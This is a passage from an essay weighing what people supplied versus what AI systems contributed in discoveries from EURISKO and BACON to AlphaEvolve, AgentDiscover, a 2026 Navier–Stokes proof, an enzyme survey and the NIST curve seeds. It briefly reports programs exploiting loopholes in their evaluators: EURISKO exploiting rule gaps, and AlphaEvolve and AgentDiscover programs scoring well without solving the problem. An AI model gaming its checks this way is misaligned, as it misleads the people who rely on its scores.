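Several of the designs exploited gaps in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 dropped to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew. It also kept a tiny, fast ship that normal weapons could not hit, after a lifeboat survived round after round in one simulation. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a very different fleet of fast, unarmoured ships.

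The 60 to 40 split of credit between Lenat and the program refers to this contest. Lenat did not calculate the figure, and he adds that neither could have won alone. By his account, EURISKO came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them, while he noticed the rest and caught errors that would have wasted a lot of time. That description alone might justify more than 40 percent for the program. If the 146 concepts, the starting fleet and the operators also count toward Lenat's share, 60 percent may be too little for him. A run without his culling would have shown how much the culling contributed, but he doesn't report one.

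The other entrants had the same rulebooks, so they provide a rough comparison. Most of them brought about 20 large ships, close to EURISKO's starting design. The game's publishers had concluded from computer analysis that such a fleet was the best possible. But the runner-up had a less extreme version of EURISKO's winning fleet. So the starting information did not make the winning design obvious, but one other entrant came fairly close to it.

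Every loophole followed from the rules Lenat had typed in, so the answer was in the program from the start in the same sense that a theorem is in its axioms. What people supplied did limit the kind of answer EURISKO could find. Lenat observes that a program experimenting on a simulator of Newton's physics might find Newton's laws, but never Einstein's. Likewise, EURISKO's findings were about the game and had little to do with real naval warfare.

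EURISKO also designed three-dimensional computer chips, but people changed the representation halfway through. The program first arranged pieces of semiconductor and soon reinvented well-known devices, including a common kind of transistor. James Gibbons, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, decided that this representation was too low-level, so the team switched to paths along which current could flow. Lenat added heuristics to guide the search at the new level, and EURISKO soon found a compact device that computes two logical functions at once. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, so searching by hand would have been impractical, but a program could succeed.

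### BACON's data and the discoverers' data

Heeffer compared BACON's input with what the historical discoverers had. One of his cases is the sine law, which describes how light bends when it passes from one material into another. For any two materials, the sine of the angle on one side divided by the sine of the angle on the other is constant.

BACON.4 received a table with the sines already worked out. Its builders acknowledged that it had no heuristics for considering sines and that they had told it to use them. The program then needed only one division to find the law. BACON.5 started from the lengths of two sides of a right-angled triangle, but the ratio of those sides is the sine, so this didn't change much.

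The table includes a vacuum, which nobody could have used in such an experiment before the mid-1600s, and it gives 0.75 for light entering water, where the correct ratio is about 1.33. In the version that Heeffer reprints, three of the values listed as sines are greater than 1, which is impossible. The program still found a constant ratio because it checked only that the numbers in the columns were proportional.

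Kepler had tables of angles but no reason to take their sines. He drew three rays of light entering water and looked for two lines in the diagram whose lengths kept the same ratio. He tried 11 ratios and rejected them all, although the right one was in his diagram. Heeffer thinks the real discovery was the idea that such a ratio must exist. He built a computer model of Kepler's method and found that only nine simple ratios remain if both lines have to start at the same point. That restriction makes the search easy, but Heeffer chose it when he already knew the law of refraction, so his model relies on some of the same hindsight that he criticises in the program BACON.

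Heeffer gives BACON too little credit for its work on Kepler's third law. BACON.3 received distances that closely match the ones Kepler used, together with a "slope" for each planet, which is the number of degrees it moves in a day. Mercury's slope is 4.091, which is 360 divided by its period of 88 days. Heeffer objects that Kepler's book contains no table of slopes, but anyone who knew the periods could have worked them out. He also says that the Earth's row fits only because the program tolerated errors. But the final column is the cube of the distance times the square of the slope, and for the Earth that gives 0.972, almost exactly the 0.971 in the table.

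Heeffer's account of how Kepler worked is a stronger objection. Kepler usually started with a proportion from geometry or music and then compared it with observations, whereas BACON starts with observations. Kepler left no record of how he reached the third law, so Heeffer infers that he used the same approach. Kepler thought of the law in March 1618, rejected it after a calculation error and returned to it in May. It then agreed so well with the data that he feared at first that he had presupposed the result "in the first assumptions".

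### A score that contained mechanics

In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University published *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, about the program that became Eureqa. The program took motion-tracking data from springs and pendulums and generated formulas, keeping the best and recombining them. Schmidt and Lipson reported that the program found laws of energy and momentum without any prior knowledge of physics. In 2012 Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer replied that mechanics was already built into the way the program scored candidate laws.

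With enough operators, a program can write endless formulas that are constant for trivial reasons. For example, sin²x + cos²x equals 1 whatever x is. BACON.1 largely avoided this problem because its operators were simple. To rule out such formulas, Schmidt and Lipson used a score that also checked whether a formula correctly predicts how one variable changes with another.

Suppose that f is a candidate formula containing a position x and a velocity v. If f stays constant during the motion, the effects of small changes in x and v must cancel:

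(∂f/∂x)Δx + (∂f/∂v)Δv = 0

Here ∂f/∂x is the rate at which f changes when only x changes. Rearranging gives the prediction:

Δv/Δx = −(∂f/∂x) / (∂f/∂v)

The left side comes from the data and the right side from the formula. For sin²x + cos²x, the right side is zero divided by zero, so the formula makes no prediction and fails.

For a weight on a spring, in units where its acceleration is −x, the data give Δv/Δx = −x/v. The energy of the weight is ½v² + ½x², for which the right side is also −x/v, so energy passes the test. This part of the method uses calculus but no mechanics, and a search could use the same score to find the constant quantity in the standard equations for predator and prey populations.

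But Schmidt and Lipson also reported finding Lagrangians. A Lagrangian is the energy of motion minus the stored energy, here ½v² − ½x², and physicists derive equations of motion from it. The Lagrangian isn't constant as the weight moves, and the formula above gives x/v, which has the wrong sign. The Lagrangian passes only if the score omits the minus sign. For a weight of mass 1, the altered score requires the acceleration to equal ∂f/∂x, which for a Lagrangian is Newton's second law, so anyone who uses this version has put the law into the evaluator.

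With two weights joined by a spring, the score also depends on which variables are compared. If each weight's position is paired with its own velocity, the total energy passes and the total momentum fails, although both are constant. Pairing the two velocities reverses the result. A person or a further search has to choose the pairs, and that choice determines which law the program finds.

Hillar and Sommer's objection is right about Lagrangians and about systems with several moving parts, but it is weaker for the energy of a single spring. Eureqa still had to find the formulas. Someone who knows that a Lagrangian must satisfy Newton's law still doesn't know the Lagrangian of a double pendulum, which is fairly complicated.

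### Laws that no model could have memorised

Kepler's third law appears many times in a language model's training text, so nobody needs to build it into the model. If the model is given the three planets in BACON.1's table and returns D³/P², it may have searched for the answer or recalled it from training. Test designers now try to distinguish the two by changing the laws.

*LLM-SRBench*, which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues published in 2025, has 239 problems of two kinds. In 111 of them, they rewrote a known equation in an unfamiliar form, for example by solving it for a different variable. In the other 128, they added invented terms to known equations from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. The best system they tested recovered the correct formula in 31.5 percent of cases. That figure dates from early 2025 and is a poor guide to what current models can do.

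The problems with invented terms guard against memorisation better than the rewritten ones. A model that has memorised the original equation can rearrange it with a few lines of algebra, so the rewritten problems partly test whether it recognises the equation in a new form. Even with invented terms, the model can still recall the rest of the equation and only has to find what is missing.

*NewtonBench*, by Tianshi Zheng and colleagues, also from 2025, goes further by changing the laws themselves. Under an altered law of gravity, for example, the force might weaken with a power of the distance other than the square. The benchmark has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, and the model has to choose its own experiments by setting the inputs and reading the results. Zheng and colleagues found that leading models could discover altered laws, but did much worse when the systems were more complicated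 or the measurements contained even a little noise. Giving the stronger models a tool for running code sometimes made them worse, because they stopped exploring too soon and settled for a formula that fitted roughly.

A correct answer on such a task is good evidence that the model did not just recite a law. But the designers still chose the variables, made sure that a compact law existed and told the model to look for it. In this respect, the model starts with about the same help as BACON.1, except that it collects its own data. The model has also learned that physical laws tend to be products of simple powers, and it can still use that pattern when the designers change an exponent.

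Poor results are harder to interpret, because knowing that gravity follows an inverse-square law helps in real research but is misleading in an altered universe, and it might mislead a physicist too. A fairer test of rediscovery would use a model trained only on text written before the discovery. Training one would be expensive, and the old text would still include hints from the discoverer's predecessors, which the discoverer also had.

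### What an audit can settle

An audit is most convincing when it refutes a specific claim. The builders' note about sines is enough to show that BACON.4 did not find the sine law from angles alone, and changing one sign shows where Newton's law could enter Eureqa's score. An audit that finds no trace of the answer in the program proves much less. Lenat's heuristics look general to a reader, but nobody can rule out that arithmetic influenced his choice of them.

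Identifying an input that people supplied also doesn't show how much work remained. Measuring that requires giving the same input to other people or programs, as Qin and Simon did when they gave students Kepler's numbers. The Traveller tournament was a similar but unplanned experiment, and it suggests that EURISKO's input left considerably more to do than BACON.1's.

People also tend to audit the results that made a program famous. Most of the scrutiny of AM concerns numbers and primes, two of its roughly 200 new concepts, which Lenat could recognise as important because he already knew number theory. Investigators who start from the primes are relying on his selection. To find out how well AM itself told valuable concepts from useless ones, they would have to examine the whole list, including the operation that inserts "false" into a set.

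## What people supplied in the AI discoveries of 2025 and 2026

Lenat printed AM's heuristics in his thesis, so anyone who suspected that he had built in the prime numbers could read them and judge. For more recent discoveries, outsiders mostly have the teams' own reports and, in the famous cases, rivals' objections. These usually show who chose the area and the question. The source of the representation is harder to trace, because a language model may describe a problem in several ways during one run, and few people read the whole transcript.

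### AlphaEvolve and its evaluators

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to improve computer programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 problems from the mathematical literature. It matched the best known answers to most of them and improved on several. A run goes as follows:

1. The user describes the problem, gives any advice in the prompt, and usually writes the evaluator, a piece of code that runs a program and scores the result.
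2. Starting from a few simple programs, the system picks some of the better-scoring ones and shows them to the language model.
3. The model writes altered versions.
4. The evaluator scores these, and the best go into the next round.

In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, AlphaEvolve writes programs that search for answers. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates with little compute. Because AlphaEvolve writes its own search heuristics, it is a working example of the higher-level search that Wiggins described. It judges each heuristic by the scores of the answers the heuristic finds, using a scoring function that people write.

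One of the 67 problems shows how little an evaluator can reveal about the answer. A candidate is a curve f that never goes below zero and lies over the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. Its score is:

S(f) = [max over t of ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx] / [∫ f(x) dx]²

The numerator is the largest overlap between the curve and a mirror image of it that slides along the axis. The denominator is the square of the area under the curve. Mathematicians want to know how low S can go. A flat curve scores 2, and the curve 1/√(2x + 1/2) scores π/2, or about 1.571. Before AlphaEvolve, the record was 1.50992, and mathematicians had proved that no curve can score below 1.28. In one set of experiments, AlphaEvolve beat the record with a cheap language model for a few dollars. The formula does not show what a good curve looks like, so people supplied only the question and the evaluator here.

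Other evaluators took more thought to design. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they touch one another, the obvious score is the number that touch, but this scores a near miss no higher than a hopeless arrangement. Georgiev and colleagues got better and faster results with a score based on the distances between the cylinders. Some programs also found loopholes in the evaluator. For example, if it checks only certain points to confirm that a curve stays above zero, a program can let the curve dip below zero between them. Somebody then has to notice the loophole and write a stricter test.

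Advice in the prompt also mattered, as an experiment with Nikodym sets shows. A Nikodym set is a collection of points in a q × q grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the collection. The aim is to use as few points as possible. When q is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only around q log q. When the team told it that leaving out q^(3/2) was possible, but not how, it immediately came within a constant factor of that figure and eventually reached it. For q = 10,201, ignoring constants, the difference is between leaving out about 94,000 points and about a million.

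Knowing that a good answer exists can itself be a large contribution. Georgiev and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its users were experts on the problem. They don't give figures for this, and the effect would be hard to measure because experts also know which problems are worth trying.

For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve proposed a complicated construction that another Google system, Deep Think, had difficulty analysing. The team simplified it by hand, added ideas from probability and got a better result than both AlphaEvolve's and the best in the literature. The AI systems did more for the related Kakeya sets in three dimensions. AlphaEvolve found a construction, Deep Think proved that it works, and a third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer can check.

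In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's Kakeya construction matched a published one except on a small part of the space. The team had not given AlphaEvolve the paper with the published construction, but that paper may have been in the language model's training data.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody has had time to look for, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. They published their failures along with their successes, which makes this the easiest of the recent cases to judge. A log of every version of each prompt and evaluator would also help, and so would repeat runs that leave out the expert advice, as the Nikodym experiment did.

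### AgentDiscover and the choice of strategy

In AlphaEvolve, a rule that people wrote before the run decides which earlier programs the language model sees. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) removes that rule and hands the search to a coding agent, a language model that can write and run code. The agent decides which attempts to revisit, which experiments to run and when to abandon an idea. A database keeps every attempt with its score, its ancestors and the ideas behind it, so the agent can imitate a standard selection rule with one query or ignore such rules altogether. When the agent gets stuck, it records a lesson and stops. A new agent takes over with the same database but none of the first agent's reasoning.

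The agent has no control over the evaluator, which runs on a separate server. Lenat had to protect part of EURISKO's code in a similar way.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared AgentDiscover with three systems that keep the search strategy within limits set by their designers (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX) and with CORAL, in which agents also direct their own search. Within each row below, every system used the same language model:

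| Task | Best of the three designer-led systems | CORAL | AgentDiscover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program on a simulated chip, in cycles for $100 (lower is better) | 1,098 | 1,148 | 960 |
| Scheduling database transactions (higher is better) | 3,984 | 4,566 | 4,651 |
| Packing circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.6320 | 2.6360 | 2.6360 |
| Signal processing, with a corrected evaluator (higher is better) | 0.7635 | 0.7790 | 0.7948 |

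AgentDiscover had the best score on seven of eleven mathematical and engineering tasks, including the last three above, and tied for best on the other four. Its programs would also have beaten all the human entrants in seven past programming contests. It lowered the record on the curve problem above to 1.50274, but it could search the web for that task and so may have built on published curves.

The results favour letting the agent plan, but less clearly than the totals suggest, because each figure comes from a single run and some margins are small. On the simulated chip, CORAL did worse than EvoX, so giving an agent control of the search isn't enough by itself. Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute AgentDiscover's advantage over CORAL to its memory management, which people designed.

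The evaluator for the signal-processing task had a flaw that let programs score well without solving the problem. With the flawed evaluator, AgentDiscover led CORAL by 0.9259 to 0.8229. After the team corrected it, the lead shrank from about 0.10 to about 0.016. Better searchers are also better at finding programs that exploit such flaws, and here people had to spot the flaw.

AgentDiscover's new freedom is smaller than it sounds, because the search strategy is not one of the five decisions. People chose the area, the question, the form of the answers and the evaluator, as they do for AlphaEvolve, and the agent took over the heuristics. There is also some reason to doubt how much the old strategies contributed. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite a comparison by Gupta and colleagues in which none of 30 fixed strategies reliably beat a simple baseline.

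The researchers have not yet analysed which strategies their agents used. An agent that invented a new way of searching would deserve more credit than one that copied a rule from a textbook. The database and session transcripts should already contain the answer, if someone labels each choice in them.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to the motion of fluids. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with the speed at some point growing without limit in a finite time. Such a breakdown is called a singularity or blowup. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The official statement has four versions. The flow always stays smooth in versions A and B, and it can break down in C and D.

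On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof of C and D. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid develops a singularity even though its energy stays finite. The proof has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

People had therefore settled the area and the question long before the run, and the proof checker was a ready-made evaluator. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) also describes what the company's staff did while the agents worked:

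- On 1 September, they heard rumours that two Millennium problems had fallen. They set groups of agents to work on all the open ones, and on some easier problems.
- They gave versions A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so the choice of wording did not give away the answer.
- Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, proved that a fluid without viscosity can blow up with no outside force. Such a fluid obeys the Euler equations. This surprised the staff, who then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof.
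- They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to others. The group that succeeded had received such help.
- They replaced the model with a further trained version when one became available.

The agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the first one started. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

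These interventions resemble a laboratory director moving staff to the project that is going well. They added no mathematics that the agents had not produced themselves. But by dropping the other problems, people chose which question the agents would work on, and that choice may have mattered a great deal. Nobody tested its effect by running a second group of 10,000 agents that had to make the choice alone.

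The staff also chose what to show. Less than half of the roughly 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) that the agents wrote went into Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI's account includes no results on the other Millennium problems.

### Whether the proof needed new concepts

A person can set a question without having the concepts needed to answer it. Mathematicians had long asked which equations they could solve with a formula made of arithmetic and roots. Around 1830, Évariste Galois answered by studying the symmetries among an equation's solutions, and introduced the idea of a group, which is now basic to much of mathematics. In the terms used for BACON, the question settled the area and the evaluator but left the representation open. So a system that solves somebody else's problem may still do the kind of work that Chalmers and colleagues value most.

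According to published accounts, people supplied much of the representation for Navier–Stokes. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's team relied heavily on a strategy by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, as did a rival team, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Scientific American, most experts left out the term for outside force because they expected a blowup with or without it. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa realised that this term might be enough to cause a blowup.

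Their method combines an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, into a new solution that has a singularity. The prize problem requires a smooth force, but the combined force may not be smooth. The AI teams had to overcome this limitation. OpenAI describes its solution as a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches like spaghetti. Some terms in the equations grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

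Closing the gap was clearly hard, since the inventors of the approach had not done it and Buckmaster says his own work with AI models went slowly for most of a year. But that difficulty isn't evidence of a new concept, because the missing piece could be a very long and delicate calculation with familiar concepts. Neither Quanta nor OpenAI names a concept that the agents introduced. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

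The Euler proof may be the better place to look for new concepts. It involves no outside force, so the Spanish pair's method could not have worked there unchanged. A mathematician could check fairly directly by listing the definitions in the two Lean files and seeing which of them appear in earlier papers. It would take longer to see whether others find those definitions useful for different problems, as it did with the concept of a group.

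### Where the method came from

The rumour that started OpenAI's effort was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. They had been using AI models, including OpenAI's, and by 22 August they had a computer-checked proof that the Euler equations can blow up with an outside force. They announced it hours before OpenAI announced its own result. As Quanta reports, Buckmaster's statement appears to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have had access to this work and benefited from it.

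OpenAI denies this. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says it's unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. It points out that its proofs differ significantly from theirs, and that its Euler result is for a fluid with no outside force.

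The difference between the results supports OpenAI, but an idea can help someone prove a different theorem. Similarities would not prove much either, because both teams started from the same published papers.

OpenAI accepts that it heard the rumour, and the Nikodym experiment suggests that the rumour could have mattered even if no mathematics leaked. A report that someone has solved a problem is a strong hint that current methods are enough. Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved the prize problem, but the report was close enough to the truth to make the attempt look worthwhile. The prompts would show whether staff passed the hint on to the agents, and OpenAI says that it offered to let Buckmaster and Alpöge see all of them.

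A full answer would take four kinds of record:

- the prompts and Codex summaries, with the time of each
- the web pages that the agents opened (they could read a stored copy of the internet)
- the messages in which the successful idea first appears
- a list of the data used to train the model, including any that came from users

The training data is the most important for the dispute and the hardest for outsiders to inspect.

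### Enzymes with repeats

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered a system of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Its gene sits next to a partner gene and a row of repeating DNA units, each about 200 letters long. This layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that became the basis for gene editing. Anthropic writes in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

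*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, explains why the work might be more than a large database search. Biologists search billions of sequences with programs that sort them by features chosen in advance, so the programs miss anything unusual in other ways. A person reading the DNA can notice such things but can't read enough of it. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could notice them too. They chose reverse transcriptases as a test case and had Claude survey the DNA around the genes for these enzymes, using a collection of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins.

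The agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). The transcripts show that Claude found the new family by looking directly at the DNA and recognising the odd repeats. Yoon and colleagues traced this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

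If nobody told Claude to look for repeats, then Claude itself made part of the choice of representation by deciding which feature of the data mattered. But Yoon and colleagues note that bacterial reverse transcriptases often have a partner protein and nearby DNA for noncoding RNA. Someone who knew this would expect interesting finds near the genes for these enzymes, so choosing them as the test case already pointed the agents to a promising place.

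Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares statements from Anthropic that give somewhat different impressions of the human role. According to the announcement, the scientists contributed only "the initial prompt and the lab work". The technical report describes a first phase "without human intervention", which took 949 agent sessions and 21.5 hours, and a second in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". These statements are compatible if the discovery consists of noticing the repeats, but harder to reconcile if it also includes working out what the repeats are.

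Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years and known about the repeats for more than a year. They had not published this, but had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Anthropic replies that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists can't see them. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre does not allege deliberate copying and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

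Mestre's suspicion is reasonable, but two groups finding the same repeats is weak evidence for it. Anyone who examines the DNA can find the repeats, and Mestre's team presumably did so without Anthropic's help. The initial prompt would be much better evidence, because it would show whether Claude was asked for anything surprising near a reverse transcriptase, and so had to take the important step itself, or was asked for repeats and partner genes and mainly had to check for them.

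Other biologists object to calling the find a discovery. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) points out that the enzyme was already known and that the pattern around it is new. It quotes a biologist's widely shared post saying that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. As of early October, nobody at Anthropic knew what the system does, and Yoon and colleagues had not shown that the enzyme is active. If the system turns out to be important, the people who establish its function will have supplied much of that importance, as Bateson and others did for Mendel's work.

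Besides the prompt, an investigator would want the transcripts of all 949 sessions, including those on the candidates that the agents rejected. These would show what the agents counted as interesting and whether anyone had told them to count it as such. The investigator would also want to know how many earlier surveys the team had run with other prompts or other families of enzymes, because a find from the first attempt is more impressive than one from the thirtieth.

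### The seeds of the NIST curves

In each of these cases, human knowledge helped the search or may have helped it. The next case went differently because what people believed was wrong.

Many secure websites and devices use elliptic curves, a type of equation, to produce digital signatures. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of recommended curves. Each came with a "seed", a string of 20 bytes that a scrambling procedure called a hash function turns into part of the curve's formula. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining them. The hash function makes it practically impossible to pick a curve first and work back to a seed, but someone could try seeds until one produced a weak curve, so some people suspected a back door.

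According to the usual story, Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, made the seeds in 1997 by hashing a joke. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes a recollection that the joke was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but nobody remembered the exact words. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for the phrase, and people searched for it.

*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke. In under half an hour, Claude found that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock.

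Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by rewriting the procedure from scratch. The program initializes drand48 with the time in seconds and reads its output 20 bytes at a time. It tries each group as a seed and rejects those that don't produce a valid curve. The seed of P-256, the most familiar curve, is the 1,842nd group after a start at 01:52:34 Greenwich time on 16 August 1997. The procedure produces about twice as many acceptable seeds as NIST published, and nobody has explained why the others were left out.

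The answer also removes most of the reason for suspicion. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so even if the NSA could have chosen any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 acceptable curves after it, it would have had only about a billion options, or 30 bits. The attack that two cryptographers had described needed 70 bits.

The same arithmetic shows that the search space is small enough for a computer to explore if someone suspects drand48 and the clock. The hunters were looking for a joke instead, so their search space contained every sentence that Solinas might have found funny, but not the answer. They had the right question and a perfect evaluator, since a proposed method either reproduces the published seeds or doesn't. The difficulty was the representation, which they got wrong because they relied on a memory of what form the answer would take.

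On this evidence, Claude chose the representation and chose it better than people had. How impressive that is depends on how obvious the choice was. Starting a random number generator from the clock is a very common programming habit, and a programmer who had never heard the story might have thought of it quite early, but the bounty had been open for three years. The employee may also have contributed by leaving the joke out of the prompt, which was a decision about framing. Steve Weis, a member of Anthropic's team, had written an article about the story, so the team knew what it was leaving out.

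Valsorda and Anthropic also differ on who solved the riddle. Valsorda names ten people at Anthropic, while Anthropic's headline credits Claude. The transcript would help settle how much the staff and Claude each contributed. It should show whether the prompt suggested random number generators, how many other ideas Claude tried first, and whether Claude recalled the joke from its training and set it aside. A list of earlier attempts would also help, since staff may have asked the same question several times in different words.

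### Who decided what

In the table, "people" includes people outside the project, such as the mathematicians who posed the Navier–Stokes problem. No system chose its own area, so none reached the top of King's scale of autonomy. The cases differ most in the representation.

| Case | Area | Question | Representation | Evaluator | Outputs to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | People | People | People set the form of the answer, and the system wrote its own search methods | People, with repairs after loopholes appeared | People, who also reported failures |
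| AgentDiscover | People | People | People set the form of the answer, and the agent chose its strategy and tools | People, who kept it out of the agent's reach | People |
| Navier–Stokes | People | People, who also moved agents to it during the run | People supplied the layered method, and the agents at least extended it | People, with a proof checker | People |
| Enzymes with repeats | People | People set the survey, and Claude picked out the anomaly | Claude in part, if the prompt did not mention repeats | Uncertain without the prompt | Claude cut 3,500 candidates to 20, and people chose what to announce |
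| Curve seeds | People | People | Claude, if the prompt did not suggest generators | People, by asking for a match with the published seeds | People |

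## Whether AI systems can choose good research questions

These cases are poor evidence on whether an AI system could choose a good research question by itself, because people did most of the choosing. To test that, researchers have to let the system choose the question. They also have to report every run, because if they publish only the best output, they have done part of the choosing.

### The AI Scientist and its second version

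The AI Scientist, the 2024 system that proposed changes to small machine-learning models and wrote papers about them, met neither condition. Fujimura (2026) points out in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* that its users named the subfield and that it worked from code templates. The AI Scientist-v2 followed in 2025 without the templates. It explored a branching tree of experiments, and one of three papers it wrote scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

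Dropping the templates gave the system more control over the representation, because people no longer chose its starting code. But people still decided where it should look, and its developers "selected the most promising complete output" before submission. One in three is therefore the success rate of papers that people had already selected. Estimating the system's own rate would require knowing how many outputs the developers passed over and how good those were.

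### An agent that picks its own question

Ko Fujimura, of Otsuma Women's University in Japan, let the agent choose the research question and reported every run of the finished system. A person sets the area in one or two sentences. A research agent built on the OpenAI model gpt-6.1-sol then finds a question, does the study and writes the paper. A second OpenAI model criticises the agent's five best candidate questions. Claude Opus 5.5 reruns the analysis and then reviews the draft. Another copy of Claude starts the sessions and passes on the review, but gives no research advice.

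The agent doesn't find its question unaided. Fujimura wrote a procedure of about 2,400 words, which goes roughly like this:

1. Write down the first three questions that come to mind and mark them as obvious.
2. List at least six technologies that became possible around 2024 or later. For each, look for people outside computer science who could not make some judgement before and now could.
3. Write at least twelve questions and put them through six checks. One check is whether the answer already follows from definitions, and another is whether public data exist to test it.
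4. Score the candidates, get the critique, and choose the one with the highest total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability.

This closely resembles the search for a problem that Simon had in mind, with operators in step 2 and an evaluator in steps 3 and 4. The objection about Wiggins's higher-level search can also be raised here, because a person wrote the operators and the evaluator. The agent supplied the technologies, the questions and the scores.

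Fujimura reached this version after 13 development runs, mostly by rewriting the instructions. Some of the changes were tiny, and the candidate questions moved a long way:

| What the instructions said about the area | Research model | What the candidates were about |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (run 1) | gpt-6-sol | Mathematics, 2 of 2 |
| Computer science, for readers who are future research agents (run 6) | Claude Opus 5.5 | AI behaviour or research practice, 16 of 19 |
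| Computer science, for researchers and practitioners (run 9) | gpt-6.1-sol | Computer systems, 11 of 15 |
| No field, but a hint about societal problems and open data (run 11) | gpt-6.1-sol | Societal problems, 14 of 15 |
| The same hint, starting from recent technologies (run 13) | Claude Opus 5.5 | Societal problems, 15 of 15 |

In run 10, seven of the 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates. The instructions had limited the run's own storage and computing, and the agent apparently took its topics from those limits. That looks unimaginative, although Simon found the problem he worked on throughout his career in a professor's project on playgrounds.

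Fujimura doesn't treat these runs as a controlled comparison because other parts of the instructions, and sometimes the model, changed at the same time. The sentence that removed the field of computer science also added the hint about society, so the shift to 14 of 15 came from swapping one area for another. Only the first run had no area. It also had no procedure for choosing a question, and the agent took up a classical probability problem and finished in about 12 minutes of its three hours.

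### Five runs and 77 questions

Fujimura then froze the system and reported five consecutive runs. All five ran on one laptop, using language models hosted online, and each produced a revised paper. Once a run had started, the research agent received only the text of the review and messages to resume after interruptions. Choosing the question took 33 to 72 minutes.

The agents wrote 77 candidate questions, every one about society or the environment. The five they chose asked:

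- whether satellite data can reveal a year's change in tree cover
- how much published weather forecasts reveal about the chance that several places get too hot at once
- how to resample locations to track the diversity of Swiss crops
- how the choice of training points affects the mapping of small wetlands
- whether satellite data help to match wetlands with similar water conditions

None of these appears in the instructions, so the agents formulated their own problems, which puts them close to Level 4 on King's scale.

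Four of the five studies used AlphaEarth, a set of numerical summaries of each year's satellite observations, although the runs had no access to one another. All five runs had listed it among their technologies. The procedure requires a technology that is new, has public outputs and can be tested against public records. Few technologies meet all three requirements, which explains much of the overlap.

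Two more AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, each reviewed every final paper twice. On average, they rated the research questions 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5, respectively. Gemini rated all five papers good enough for a workshop, while Muse's reviews were less certain. Neither model clearly recommended any paper for the main programme of a leading venue. Nineteen of the 20 reviews described the main answer as partly predictable from the study's design.

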